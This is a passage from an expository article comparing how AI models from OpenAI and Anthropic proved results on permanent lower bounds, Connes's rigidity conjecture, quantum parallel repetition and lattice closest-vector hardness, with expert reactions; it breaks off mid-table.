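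Much of the structure that the two proofs share was already in the literature, so the similarity doesn't suggest that Fable had seen Astra's proof. OpenAI's chapter describes a 2025 paper by Pavel Hrubeš and Pushkar Joglekar as "an especially close antecedent". They had also used blocks of about $\log n$ cells, packed about $n^2/\log n$ of them into the table and added up the results, but for a different way of computing the permanent. Both models may have encountered their paper. The new step is proving that such a short block has about $n^2$ independent coefficients, and the two models' proofs differ there. Anyone checking the Anthropic paper can concentrate on that step, since the rest closely follows known methods and an argument that Astra has formalized in Lean.

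### The circuit bound is missing

OpenAI's other bound is that circuits for the permanent need at least on the order of $n^2\log\log n$ steps. The Anthropic paper has no counterpart to it, so as far as the paper shows, Fable matched problem 5 only in part. The paper's method couldn't have produced a circuit bound, because it counts how often variables occur in a formula, and a circuit can read each variable once and reuse it any number of times.

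Astra needed a completely different argument for circuits. It starts with a theorem that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published in 1983. If a circuit computes a polynomial with $L$ multiplications, another circuit can compute all of its partial derivatives with at most $3L$. Now set $k$ combinations of these derivatives equal to fixed numbers and count the solutions. Each multiplication corresponds to a quadratic equation, so there can be at most $2^{3L}$ isolated solutions. If the polynomial has degree $d$ and is suitably well behaved, there are $(d-1)^k$, and therefore

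$$L\ge\frac{k\log_2(d-1)}{3}.$$

"Well behaved" means that the derivatives are all zero together only on a small set of points. The permanent itself fails this test, because all its derivatives are zero whenever two rows of the table are. *How the Ideas Came Together* describes several failed attempts to get around this. Astra eventually filled part of the table with constants that make unwanted products cancel. A simple case shows how this works:

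$$\operatorname{per}\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&1&1\\x_3&x_4&1&1\\y_1&y_2&1&-1\\y_3&y_4&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=-2(x_1x_4+x_2x_3)+2(y_1y_4+y_2y_3).$$

The 4×4 permanent has split into two small permanents that share no variables. A larger version of this trick, with constants built from roots of unity, produces a sum of many separate pieces that passes the test. There, $k$ is at least $n^2/48$ and $d$ is about $\tfrac14\log_2 n$, which is where the double logarithm comes from.

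The gain over the trivial bound is tiny. With the constants in Astra's theorem, the new bound exceeds $n^2$ only when $n$ is larger than $2^{2^{147}}$. The theorem matters because it shows that the number of steps can't stay proportional to the number of entries as the table grows.

It is unclear why Fable's paper covers only formulas and not circuits. Fable may have tried to prove the circuit bound and failed, or it may never have been asked to. OpenAI's announcement mentions lower bounds for both circuits and formulas but gives a figure only for formulas, $n^4/\log n$. Someone writing a problem statement from it could easily have asked only for a better formula bound. Astra may have started from a similar request, since *How the Ideas Came Together* notes that $n^4/\log n$ "certainly supplies a fixed supercubic exponent", which sounds like checking the result against what was asked for.

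Other models have since worked on the circuit result. Astra's theorem covers only circuits without division, and *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (2026) extends it to circuits with division. Its author produced the proofs with Claude and two of OpenAI's Sol models. They could build on Astra's published argument, so their work is weak evidence about whether Fable could have found the original bound.

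### What complexity theorists said

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in an August 2026 blog post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that of all ten results, the circuit bound personally excited him most. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Henry Yuen, who listed new circuit lower bounds among the questions whose importance he feels "in my bones".

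Two commenters on Aaronson's post, Robert and Tuque Offsets, disagreed. Both seem to know the field well, and they pointed out that other explicit polynomials already had stronger lower bounds. In terms of the number of variables, $N=n^2$, Astra's circuit bound is $N\log\log N$, while Baur and Strassen had reached $N\log N$ for other polynomials in the 1980s. Astra's formula bound is $N^2/\log N$, while an elementary symmetric polynomial already had a bound of $N^2$. Tuque Offsets granted that applying the classical techniques to the permanent was "non-trivial work" but thought it "far from being a breakthrough".

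Tuque Offsets also doubted that these proofs lead toward separating VP from VNP, and the methods' limits support that doubt. Separating the classes requires a bound that outgrows every fixed power of $n$, but the formula method can't go beyond $n^4/\log n$. The circuit method can't go beyond about $n^2\log n$, because $k$ is at most $n^2$ and $d$ is at most $n$.

Tuque Offsets also complained that OpenAI presented old techniques without proper credit. OpenAI's chapter does call the formula method "standard", but not until section 8, and it doesn't credit Nechiporuk and Kalorkoti with the idea until section 12. The Anthropic paper names both in its abstract, though it doesn't mention Hrubeš and Joglekar.

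Aaronson asked why the circuit bound had been stuck at $n^2$ for decades if known methods were enough to improve it. Robert replied that researchers had concentrated instead on how large a determinant must be to express the permanent. Robert had never heard anyone ask for a better circuit bound and suspected that many experts could have found one. Aaronson answered that in that case "humanity kind of has no one to blame but itself for the oversight". Later, in September, OpenAI released a manuscript whose title announces a cubic lower bound for a version of the determinant question, where the best earlier bounds were quadratic.

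Fable's result supports Robert's view for the formula bound. If the paper comes from the Fable runs, a second model proved the bound within a day, without access to the first proof, by adding one new step to a known method. The circuit bound, which Robert and Aaronson were arguing about, has no such second proof.

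## Problem 4: Connes's rigidity conjecture

Connes's conjecture is about whether one can recover a group from an algebra built out of it. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The von Neumann algebra $L(G)$ of a group $G$ is built on a space with one coordinate axis for each element of $G$, so the space has infinitely many dimensions if $G$ is infinite. Each element $g$ permutes the axes by sending the axis of $h$ to the axis of $gh$. $L(G)$ consists of these permutations and everything one can make from them by adding, scaling, multiplying and taking limits.

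Two groups $G$ and $H$ have the same algebra if one can match the operators in $L(G)$ with those in $L(H)$ so that sums, products and adjoints (the counterpart of transposing a matrix) agree. The match doesn't have to pair the original permutations with each other, so different groups can share an algebra. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group if one drops multiples of 4 after adding, and one has to add 1 four times to get back to 0. Two light switches also give a group with four moves (flip neither, the first, the second or both), but every move undoes itself. Both algebras amount to lists of four numbers that one adds and multiplies entry by entry.

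### The two conditions

The conjecture applies to groups that meet two conditions. The first is that the group is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". The conjugates of $g$ are the elements $hgh^{-1}$, and in an ICC group every element except the identity has infinitely many of them. If some other element had only finitely many, the sum of their permutations would commute with the whole algebra, and one could use it to split the algebra into smaller pieces. Without this condition, the algebra can lose much of the information about the group. In an abelian group, where the order of moves doesn't matter, each element's only conjugate is itself, and all countably infinite abelian groups have the same algebra.

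The other condition, property (T), comes from David Kazhdan's work in the 1960s. Suppose a group acts on a space by transformations that preserve length, and for every finite set of group elements, there are unit vectors that those elements all move as little as one likes. If the group has property (T), then there is a nonzero vector that the whole group leaves fixed.

The integers don't have this property. If a list of numbers, infinite in both directions, has $1/\sqrt N$ in $N$ consecutive places and 0 everywhere else, shifting it by one place changes only two entries, so for large $N$ it hardly moves. But a list that doesn't move at all must have the same number everywhere, and unless that number is 0, its length is infinite and it doesn't belong to the space. The 3×3 integer matrices with determinant 1 do have property (T).

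The algebra of an ICC group without property (T) can lose nearly all information about the group. A group is amenable if its action on its own axes has almost fixed vectors like those listed above. Alain Connes proved in 1976 that all amenable ICC groups have the same algebra. No infinite amenable group has property (T), and mathematicians expected property (T) to prevent this loss of information.

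### The conjecture and earlier progress

Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that if $G$ and $H$ are countable ICC groups with property (T) and $L(G)\cong L(H)$, then $G\cong H$. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* why this was plausible. Connes had proved in 1980 that the algebra of such a group has only countably many symmetries, apart from trivial ones. The main infinite groups then known to have property (T) were lattices, such as groups of integer matrices inside groups of real matrices. George Mostow and Grigory Margulis had proved that many lattices determine the larger group that contains them, so perhaps the algebra could determine the lattice.

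Earlier results gave the conjecture some support. In 1989 Michael Cowling and Uffe Haagerup proved that for one family of lattices, the algebra determines the dimension. Sorin Popa showed in the 2000s that at most countably many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra, and in 2013 asked whether the number must be finite. Adrian Ioana, Popa and Stefaan Vaes constructed the first W\*-superrigid groups, which are groups completely determined by their algebras. The first such groups with property (T) followed in 2023. *W\*-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center* (2025) added the first example with an infinite center, which lies outside the ICC case.

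Meanwhile, mathematicians found many groups with property (T) that look nothing like lattices, and according to Zhou, specialists came to regard the general conjecture as too broad. So even if Fable's problem statement revealed that the conjecture was false, a specialist might have guessed that without being told.

### Astra's infinite family

Astra builds each of its groups from an infinite abelian group $A$ and a group $K$ of matrices that acts on it. The elements are pairs, which multiply by the rule $(a,k)(b,h)=(a+k\cdot b,\;kh)$. The Fourier transform turns $A$ into a space $\widehat A$, whose points are the ways of assigning a complex number of size 1 to each element of $A$ so that addition becomes multiplication. As OpenAI's paper explains, the algebra of the combined group depends only on $\widehat A$ as a probability space and on how $K$ moves its points. Recovering $A$ also requires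 knowing how to add the points of $\widehat A$. Astra therefore looked for one probability space with two essentially different additions, both compatible with $K$.

A space of four points $(x,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are bits, shows the idea:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(x,y)+(x',y')&=(x+x',\;y+y'),\\
(x,y)\boxplus(x',y')&=(x+x',\;y+y'+xx').
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule for $+$ describes the two light switches. The rule for $\boxplus$ describes the numbers 0 to 3 in binary, with $x$ as the ones digit, $y$ as the twos digit and $xx'$ as the carry. Under both rules, each point has probability 1/4.

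Astra needed a version with infinitely many digits that the matrices in $K$ respect. The matrices are 4×4, and their entries are polynomials in $t$ with integer coefficients. They act on vectors $v$ of four polynomials whose coefficients are bits. A point of Astra's space is a pair $(\ell,q)$, where $\ell(v)$ is a linear function with values 0 and 1, and $q(v\otimes v)$ is a quadratic one. Astra combines them into

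$$F(v)=\ell(v)+2\,q(v\otimes v)\pmod 4.$$

Adding two such functions produces the carry $\ell(v)\ell'(v)$, which is quadratic in $v$ and so can be added to the $q$ part. The formula doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, so the matrices preserve it.

The two additions give different groups with the same algebra. Astra chose $K$ so that no element except the identity ever gives the identity when repeatedly multiplied by itself. In the combined groups, only elements of the abelian part can do so. With plain addition, adding two copies of any such element gives the identity, but with the carry some elements need four copies.

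Property (T) was harder to establish because attaching an infinite abelian group to $K$ can destroy the property. *How the Ideas Came Together* describes an earlier attempt that started from two finite groups with the same algebra. Putting them directly into a larger group broke the ICC condition, and spreading the difference over infinitely many coordinates broke property (T).

The successful proof uses a counting argument. A nonzero quadratic function of bits takes the value 1 on at least a quarter of its inputs. Astra could use only primitive vectors, whose four polynomials have no common factor, because $K$ can turn any primitive vector into any other. About an eighth of all vectors are not primitive, so at least an eighth are primitive and also give the value 1. That is about a seventh of the primitive vectors, and any fixed positive fraction is enough. With 3×3 matrices, a quarter of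 the vectors would not be primitive, so the estimate would not guarantee that any primitive vector gives the value 1.

Astra then delayed the carry to get infinitely many groups. In the group $\Gamma_n$, the digit that produces a carry is $n$ places further along, so $4n$ digits never produce one. The delay changes neither the probability space nor the action of $K$, so the algebra stays the same. But the group determines $n$, because a finite set that any isomorphism would preserve has $2^{4n}$ elements.

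The family disproves the conjecture and answers Popa's question, since infinitely many of these groups can share an algebra. It leaves open a narrower version that Zhou attributes to Cyril Houdayer. Under this version, two lattices in simple Lie groups of higher rank can have the same algebra only if the Lie groups are the same. This would imply, for example, that the groups of integer matrices of determinant 1 in dimensions 3 and 5 have different algebras.

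### The two groups in the Anthropic paper

*Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, the paper that probably came from the Fable runs, uses more familiar groups. One of them, here the "plain" group, consists of the maps $v\mapsto gv+n$ of four-dimensional space. The vector $n$ has integer entries, and $g$ belongs to $\mathrm{Sp}_4(\mathbb Z)$, the 4×4 integer matrices that preserve a standard antisymmetric product $\omega$ of two vectors. The "half-step" group consists of the maps

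$$v\mapsto gv+n+\tfrac12W(g),\qquad W(g)=\big(\operatorname{diag}(AB^T),\operatorname{diag}(CD^T)\big),$$

where $A,B,C,D$ are the 2×2 blocks of $g$. Some matrices therefore come with a compulsory half-step in certain directions. The half-steps are consistent, because $W(gh)$ and $W(g)+gW(h)$ differ only by even numbers.

In the plain group, taking $n=0$ gives one map for each matrix, and these maps form a group. No such choice exists in the half-step group. The paper proves this by counting the zeros of $q(v)=v_1v_3+v_2v_4$ modulo 2. There are nine among the 15 nonzero vectors of bits, but a consistent choice of maps would require eight or none.

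The paper again uses the Fourier transform to show that the algebras agree. Shifts by integer vectors become waves on a four-dimensional torus, a cube with opposite faces glued together. A half-step becomes half a wave, $e^{\pi i\langle W(g),x\rangle}$, which can change sign where two faces are glued. No element of the plain group has such a jump, but the group's algebra contains all bounded measurable functions on the torus, including those that jump, so it contains operators that act like half-steps.

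Multiplying these operators still produces wrong signs, so the paper adds two correction terms:

$$\Psi_g(x)=\exp\Big(\pi i\big[\langle W(g),x\rangle+q(\kappa)+\omega(\kappa,g^Tx)\big]\Big).$$

Here $x$ lies in the cube and $\kappa$ is the integer vector that brings $g^Tx$ back into it. Checking the formula takes about a page of arithmetic, and the signs cancel. Most of the other steps rely on well-known theorems, so this proof is comparatively easy to check without Lean. For instance, the plain group is a textbook example of a group with property (T).

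The paper's closing remarks on further groups with the same algebra contain an error. The paper takes two copies of the integer vectors, adds the half-step either to one copy or to both, and claims that the two resulting groups are different. They are the same, because the change of coordinates $(v,w)\mapsto(v,v+w)$ turns a half-step in $v$ alone into a half-step in both. The main theorem doesn't use this remark, but the paper gives no other way to get a third group with the same algebra.

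### A third counterexample

Zhou found another counterexample with OpenAI's Sol and had a draft of the proof by 27 July, five days before OpenAI announced Astra's. Unlike the Fable runs as Alpöge described them, this was a collaboration. The construction was found mostly by Sol and a multi-agent research system, under Zhou's mathematical guidance.

| | Astra | Anthropic paper | Sol with a mathematician |
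|---|---|---|---|
| Acting group | 4×4 matrices of integer polynomials | $\mathrm{Sp}_4(\mathbb Z)$ | 3×3 matrices of polynomials over bits, together with $\mathrm{Sp}_4$ over bits |
| Abelian part | Changes from group to group | $\mathbb Z^4$ in both groups | Same in both groups |
| Source of the difference | Addition with or without a carry | Shifts with or without half-steps | Two different actions on the abelian part |
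| Groups sharing one algebra | Infinitely many | Two | Two |

The three constructions are different, which fits Alpöge's remark that the models had found the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, but all three use a quadratic function of bits. The Anthropic paper and Zhou use the same function, $v_1v_3+v_2v_4$ up to the order of the coordinates, and both use the way symplectic matrices change it. Astra also tried symplectic groups before settling on the carry.

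If Fable had seen Astra's proof, one would expect its paper to use polynomial matrices or to tell its groups apart by how many steps their elements need to return to the identity, but it does neither. Sol's success also makes the claim about Fable easier to believe, since it shows that a public model could get this far with a specialist's help, though not that a model could do so alone.

### The September dispute

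In September, a note on PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, asserted that OpenAI's disproof was invalid. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted an excerpt from the note's abstract on 13 September. The note claims to trace Astra's construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and to find "two independent paths to failure", both formalized in Lean without errors. It concludes that the conjecture "remains open". No expert appears to have answered it publicly.

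Lean accepts OpenAI's proof, so a second Lean file can't refute the same theorem unless Lean itself is inconsistent. If the note's code compiles, it most likely proves something that doesn't contradict Astra's result. Weisstein treats the conjecture as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. Even an error in Astra's construction would not reopen the conjecture, because the other two counterexamples don't depend on Astra's.

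## Problem 6: repeating quantum games in parallel

Problem 6 is about games in which two players, Alice and Bob, work together against a referee. The referee draws a pair of questions at random, sends one to each player, and decides from their answers whether they win. Alice and Bob can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions arrive. Their best chance of winning is the classical value of the game. The entangled value, written $\omega^*$, is their best chance if they can also share entangled quantum particles and measure them before answering. Entanglement can correlate their answers in ways that no prior agreement could, though it doesn't let them send messages.

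In parallel repetition, the referee plays $n$ independent copies of the game at once. Each player sees all $n$ of their own questions before answering, and the players win only if they win every copy. The quantum parallel repetition conjecture was that if $\omega^*$ is below 1, the chance of winning all $n$ copies falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

### The CHSH game

The standard example is named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Each question is a random bit, and each answer is a bit. If both questions are 1, Alice and Bob must give different answers. Otherwise, they must give the same answer.

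Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win three of the four cases by always answering 0. They can't win all four, because Alice's answer to question 0 would have to equal Bob's answers to both questions. Bob's two answers would then be the same, but Alice's answer to question 1 would have to match one and differ from the other. The classical value is therefore 3/4.

Alice and Bob can share two entangled particles whose measurement results agree with probability $\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$ if Alice measures at angle $\alpha$ and Bob at angle $\beta$. Alice uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. The angles differ by 22.5° in the three cases that call for equal answers and by 67.5° in the fourth, so in every case they win with probability $\cos^2(22.5°)\approx 0.854$. Boris Tsirelson proved that no entangled strategy does better. Physicists have run many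 such experiments, called Bell tests, and according to Quantum Frontiers' *The shape of MIP\* = RE*, the results show that nature does not behave classically.

CHSH is an XOR game, which means that winning depends only on the questions and whether the two answers match. Richard Cleve, William Slofstra, Falk Unger and Sarvagya Upadhyay proved that entangled players can't do better in such games than by playing each copy separately. The entangled value of $k$ copies of CHSH is therefore about $0.854^k$, which is 0.205 for ten copies and roughly one in 7.5 million for a hundred.

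### Why one can't simply multiply

In other settings, players can gain by letting their answer in one copy depend on their question in another. Two copies of CHSH without entanglement show this. Players who treat the copies separately win both with probability 9/16. In a better strategy, Alice answers 0 and 0 unless both her questions are 1, in which case she answers 0 and 1. Bob also answers 0 and 0 unless both his questions are 1, in which case he answers 1 and 0. They still win each copy three-quarters of the time, but they lose both in two of the 16 possible combinations of questions instead of one, so they win both in ten instead of nine.

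With more copies, the players might arrange their losses in more elaborate ways. If $\omega^*=1-\varepsilon$, they must lose at least $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ copies on average. *How the Ideas Came Together* points out that this average doesn't rule out a strategy that sometimes loses many copies and otherwise loses none. A proof of exponential decay has to show that no strategy can bunch its losses enough to prevent that decay.

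Ran Raz proved this for classical players in 1995. Computer scientists wanted such a theorem because these games are also a kind of interactive proof, in which a referee questions two provers who may be lying. Repetition makes it very unlikely that liars pass every test.

For entangled players, the question had been open since at least 2004, though there were theorems for special kinds of games. *A parallel repetition theorem for entangled two-player one-round games under product distributions* (Jain, Pereszlényi and Yao, 2013) covered games in which Alice's question is independent of Bob's. *Anchored parallel repetition for nonlocal games* (Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen, 2015) proved exponential decay after a slight change to the game. *A parallel repetition theorem for all entangled games* (Yuen, 2016) gave the first bound for all games. That bound decreases like $n^{-1/4}\log n$, so halving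 it takes more than 16 times as many copies, whereas with exponential decay a fixed number of extra copies is enough to halve it.

### Astra's proof

Astra proved that for every game with $\omega^*(G)=1-\varepsilon<1$,

$$\omega^*(G^{\otimes n})\le\exp\left(-c\,\frac{\varepsilon^{13}}{\varepsilon+\ln(|A||B|)}\,n\right).$$

Here $G^{\otimes n}$ stands for $n$ copies of the game, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers, and $c$ is the same positive constant for all games.

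The proof follows the plan of Yuen's 2016 paper. Suppose some strategy wins all $n$ copies more often than the theorem allows. Astra picks out a small set of copies such that, if the players have won all of those, they win a random remaining copy with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/4$. To build the set, Astra keeps adding copies that the players win with probability less than $1-\varepsilon/4$, given that they have won the copies already in the set. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning the set by less than $1-\varepsilon/4$. But that chance can't drop below the chance of winning all $n$ copies, so the process soon stops.

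No strategy can win a single game of value $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\varepsilon/4$, so to get a contradiction Astra has to turn the repeated strategy into a strategy for one game. Alice and Bob would put the referee's real questions into one of the remaining copies, make up the other questions, and play as if they had already won the chosen set. Their particles would need to be in the state that winning the set would have produced, but that state depends on both real questions, and each player knows only one.

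An example in Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, shows why Raz's classical method isn't enough. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two questions of the CHSH game, and suppose the players need the state

$$\frac{|00\rangle+(-1)^{xy}|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

The questions affect only the sign between the state's two terms, which no measurement of a single particle can detect. By the classical measure of information, then, neither particle depends on the other player's question, and preparing the state should be easy. But if Alice and Bob could prepare it from their separate questions, a simple measurement would let them win CHSH every time, which Tsirelson's bound forbids.

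Astra therefore had to show that the required state is usually close to one that Alice can work out from her question and to one that Bob can work out from his. If so, a lemma by Irit Dinur, David Steurer and Thomas Vidick lets them prepare it approximately without communicating.

The difficulty is that the probability $p$ of winning the chosen set may be very small. An error that is small on average over all outcomes can be $1/p$ times larger among the wins. Astra's new step replaces the factor $1/p$ with $\ln(1/p)$. For $p=e^{-100}$, the factor is 100 instead of about $10^{43}$.

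To achieve this, Astra changed the mathematical description of a measurement. An operator $F$ gives the probability of an outcome but doesn't determine what happens to the state. Any operator $\Gamma$ with $\Gamma^\dagger\Gamma=F$ gives the right probability, and the usual choice is $\sqrt F$. With that choice, however, the error estimate gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ shrinks, and a strategy can make that eigenvalue as small as it likes. Astra instead used a whole family of operators, one for each positive number $u$:

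$$\Gamma_u(F)=F(F+u)^{-1},\qquad \int_0^\infty\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+u}\right)^2du=\sigma.$$

The integral shows that, taken together, the family gives every eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $F$ its correct weight. The operator $(F+u)^{-1}$ is called a resolvent.

If one player's hidden questions are revealed one by one in random order, a single reveal can change $F$ a lot. But Astra proved that the average squared change in the family is at most the drop in an entropy, $-F\log F$. The total drop is limited, so with $N$ reveals, a random one accounts on average for at most $1/N$ of the limit. The real question is one of these random reveals, so learning it usually changes the state very little.

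*How the Ideas Came Together* traces the resolvent to an earlier attempt that averaged over complex powers of $F$. Astra had also considered using quantum teleportation to build a counterexample to the conjecture, but the construction needed too many dimensions.

Twelve of the thirteen powers of $\varepsilon$ come from the state-preparation lemma, whose error shrinks only like a twelfth root. Zhao Song improved that part of the argument in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, which appeared on 12 August 2026 and replaced $\varepsilon^{13}$ with $\varepsilon^3$, the same power as in Thomas Holenstein's general bound for classical players. In October Jain reached $\varepsilon^3 $ by a different proof, which also limits the chance of winning noticeably more than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the copies.

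### Henry Yuen's verdict

Yuen had spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition as a graduate student and had always meant to return to it. About a month before OpenAI's announcement, he gave the exponential version to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. He responded to Astra's proof the day after it came out, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026). He presumed the proof was correct because it had a Lean formalization, but he didn't yet understand it.

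He was pleased that the proof "starts from where my paper left off". In his view, it gets past the limits of his approach with techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know collectively. He still wanted a reason to try the resolvent and some idea of what else it might prove. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque", because it goes from the statement of the problem to the resolvent in a "leap of intuition". Asking ChatGPT questions for an hour didn't help much.

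Yuen was also disappointed with the paper. It explains the routine setup at length, but the crucial construction doesn't appear until the fourth section, "without any fuss or fanfare". He wrote that a paper like this would normally make him suspect that its authors had something to hide. The chapter does announce a new estimate in its abstract and identify the lemma containing it in the third section. But as Yuen says, it doesn't define or explain the resolvent, which makes the estimate work, until the fourth section.

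### The proof in the Anthropic paper

*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, the paper that probably came from the Fable runs, also builds on Yuen's work, but uses the theorem he proved with Bavarian and Vidick. The three "anchor" a game by sometimes replacing a player's question with a blank, independently for each player. If either player gets a blank, both win that copy automatically. In the Anthropic paper, each question is blank with probability 3/4, so on average only one copy in 16 has two real questions.

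The paper converts any strategy for $N$ copies of the original game into a strategy for a much smaller number $M$ of anchored copies. Alice and Bob place the anchored copies in random positions among the $N$ and fill the blanks and the unused positions with made-up questions. If both have a blank, they can use a pair of questions that they drew together in advance, but if only one does, the made-up question has no connection to the other player's real one. The strategy may do badly on the resulting pair, which may never occur in the original game. A low score in the anchored game therefore doesn't yet imply a low score in the original.

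Let $B$ be the probability that a copy with at least one blank ends up with a properly matched pair. Here $B$ is 3/5, and the players can lower it to any value down to 0 by mismatching more pairs on purpose. Their chance of winning is a polynomial in $B$. The theorem on anchored games implies that this chance is exponentially small for all $B$ from 0 to 3/5. At $B=1$ every pair is properly matched, and the polynomial is at least as large as the strategy's chance of winning all $N$ original copies.

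The proof still has to get from 3/5 to 1. A polynomial can be tiny on an interval and huge just outside it, so the paper also bounds this one on a large disk in the complex plane. A lemma from complex analysis then shows that the polynomial is still exponentially small at $B=1$. The disk is large enough only if $N$ is vastly greater than $M$ and Alice's question is not perfectly correlated with Bob's. The paper first splits up games that fail the second condition.

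*How the Ideas Came Together* rejects both main ingredients of this proof. It rejects anchoring because anchoring changes the game, and the limited correlation between the questions because that doesn't control the players' quantum states. The Anthropic paper avoids the second objection by applying the correlation limit only to the probability of winning, which is an ordinary number. It doesn't need to prepare a quantum state because the theorem on anchored games already covers that part. This is good evidence that Fable had not seen Astra's proof, because a model working from that proof would be unlikely to choose an approach that Astra had abandoned.

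### How the bounds compare

The Anthropic paper's bound is $Ce^{-cn}$, where $C$ and $c$ depend on the game. This is enough to prove the conjecture, which requires only exponential decay at some positive rate. The factor $C$ can be removed by choosing a smaller $c$, because the value of the repeated game is never higher than that of a single game.

Astra's bound is much stronger. It depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the number of possible answers, so a referee can calculate how many copies are enough without analyzing how the questions are drawn. Anthropic's rate, which its paper calls "tiny", also depends on the correlation between the questions. It contains a factor of roughly $e^{-10\ln b/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the decay rate of the anchored game and $b$ is a number slightly above 1 that grows with the number of answers.

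For CHSH the true rate is 0.158 per copy, since $0.854\approx e^{-0.158}$. With the constants in Astra's proof, the guaranteed rate is below $10^{-35}$. If $\delta$ were one in a million, the Anthropic paper's guaranteed rate would be below $10^{-100{,}000}$.

Jain's history of the problem, written in October, includes the proofs by OpenAI and Song but not the one on Anthropic's server. That proof is 17 pages long and mostly uses standard tools from probability, Fourier analysis and complex analysis, so a specialist who trusts the theorem on anchored games could check the rest by hand.

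## Problem 7: finding the closest point of a lattice

A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few vectors, called a basis, in every possible way. In the closest vector problem, the input is a basis and a target point, which may lie off the grid, and the goal is to find the lattice point nearest to the target.

The vectors $(9,5)$ and $(14,9)$ form a basis of a lattice in the plane. The target $(6,3)$ is about 1.09 times the first vector minus 0.27 times the second. Rounding those coefficients to 1 and 0 gives the lattice point $(9,5)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$ from the target. But the closest lattice point is $(14,9)-(9,5)=(5,4)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

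Rounding fails here because the basis vectors are long and point in almost the same direction. The vectors $(4,1)$ and $(1,3)$ generate the same lattice. In this basis, the target's coordinates are about 1.36 and 0.55, which round to 1 and 1 and give $(5,4)$. A short basis like this is easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in hundreds of dimensions.

### Approximate answers

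An algorithm solves the problem within a factor $\gamma$ if the point it returns is at most $\gamma$ times as far from the target as the nearest lattice point. In the example, $(9,5)$ is within a factor of 2.55. A larger factor makes the task easier, so proving that it is still hard is a stronger result.

Such proofs use a yes-or-no version of the problem with a given radius $r$. The answer is yes if the target is at most $r$ from the lattice and no if it is more than $\gamma r$ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. With $\gamma=2$, the answer for the example is yes when $r=1.5$ and no when $r=0.7$, and either is acceptable when $r=1$.

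Astra's proof that this version is NP-hard starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every satisfiable formula into a yes case of the lattice problem and every unsatisfiable one into a no case. A fast algorithm for the lattice problem would then also solve 3SAT, and with it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The reduction has to put the target either close to the lattice or far from it without first determining whether the formula is satisfiable.

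### From almost a power to a fixed power

Peter van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that finding the exact closest point is NP-hard, and in the 1990s other researchers extended this to approximation within every constant factor. Irit Dinur, Guy Kindler, Ran Raz and Shmuel Safra reached the factor $n^{a/\log\log n}$ in a paper published in 2003, where $n$ is the dimension of the lattice and $a$ is a positive constant. This was the record until Astra proved NP-hardness for the factor $n^{1/400}$.

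Both factors are tiny for any lattice a computer could store. The 2003 theorem doesn't depend on a particular value of $a$, so the table uses $a = 1/100$ as an illustration. Logarithms are natural.

| Dimension $n$ | $n^{a/\log\log n}$ with $a=1/100$ | $n^{1/400}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1.054 | 1.035 |
| $10^{400}$ | 3.9 | 10 |
| $10^{4000}$ | about 24,000 | $10^{10}$ |

In a million dimensions, the older factor is even slightly larger than the new one. The new factor doesn't reach 2 until $n$ is $2^{400}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

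The exponent $a/\log\log n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, while 1/400 is fixed. The older factor therefore eventually falls below the other important thresholds for this problem, which are all fixed powers of $n$. One of them is $\sqrt n$. Aharonov and Regev (2005) showed in *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP* that within a factor of about $\sqrt n$, both yes and no answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If the problem were NP-hard at that factor, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which few experts believe. Hardness proofs can therefore probably get close to the exponent 1/2 but not reach it.

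Dana Moshkovitz and Priyanka Mukhopadhyay had already obtained fixed powers by assuming the Projection Games Conjecture, an unproved strengthening of the PCP theorem. The PCP theorem states that one can rewrite any proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen places. The 2003 result also relied on PCP machinery. Astra's proof needs neither the theorem nor the conjecture.

### From a formula to a lattice

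Astra first translates the formula into equations between bits, where $1+1=0$, and the task becomes finding a solution with few ones. A standard construction then turns those equations into a lattice.

The translation uses a finite field, which is a finite set where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each variable gets its own field element, called an anchor. An assignment of zeros and ones to the variables corresponds to a low-degree polynomial $Q$ that takes the assigned values at the anchors.

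For a toy version, take the field with the four elements 0, 1, $\omega$ and $\omega+1$, and two variables with anchors 0 and 1. If the first variable is 1 and the second is 0, then $Q(X)=X+1$. At the other two points, $Q(\omega)=\omega+1$ and $Q(\omega+1)=\omega$. Astra records these values in a table of bits, with a row for each point that isn't an anchor and a column for each possible value:

| Point | 0 | 1 | $\omega$ | $\omega+1$ |
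|---|---|---|---|---|
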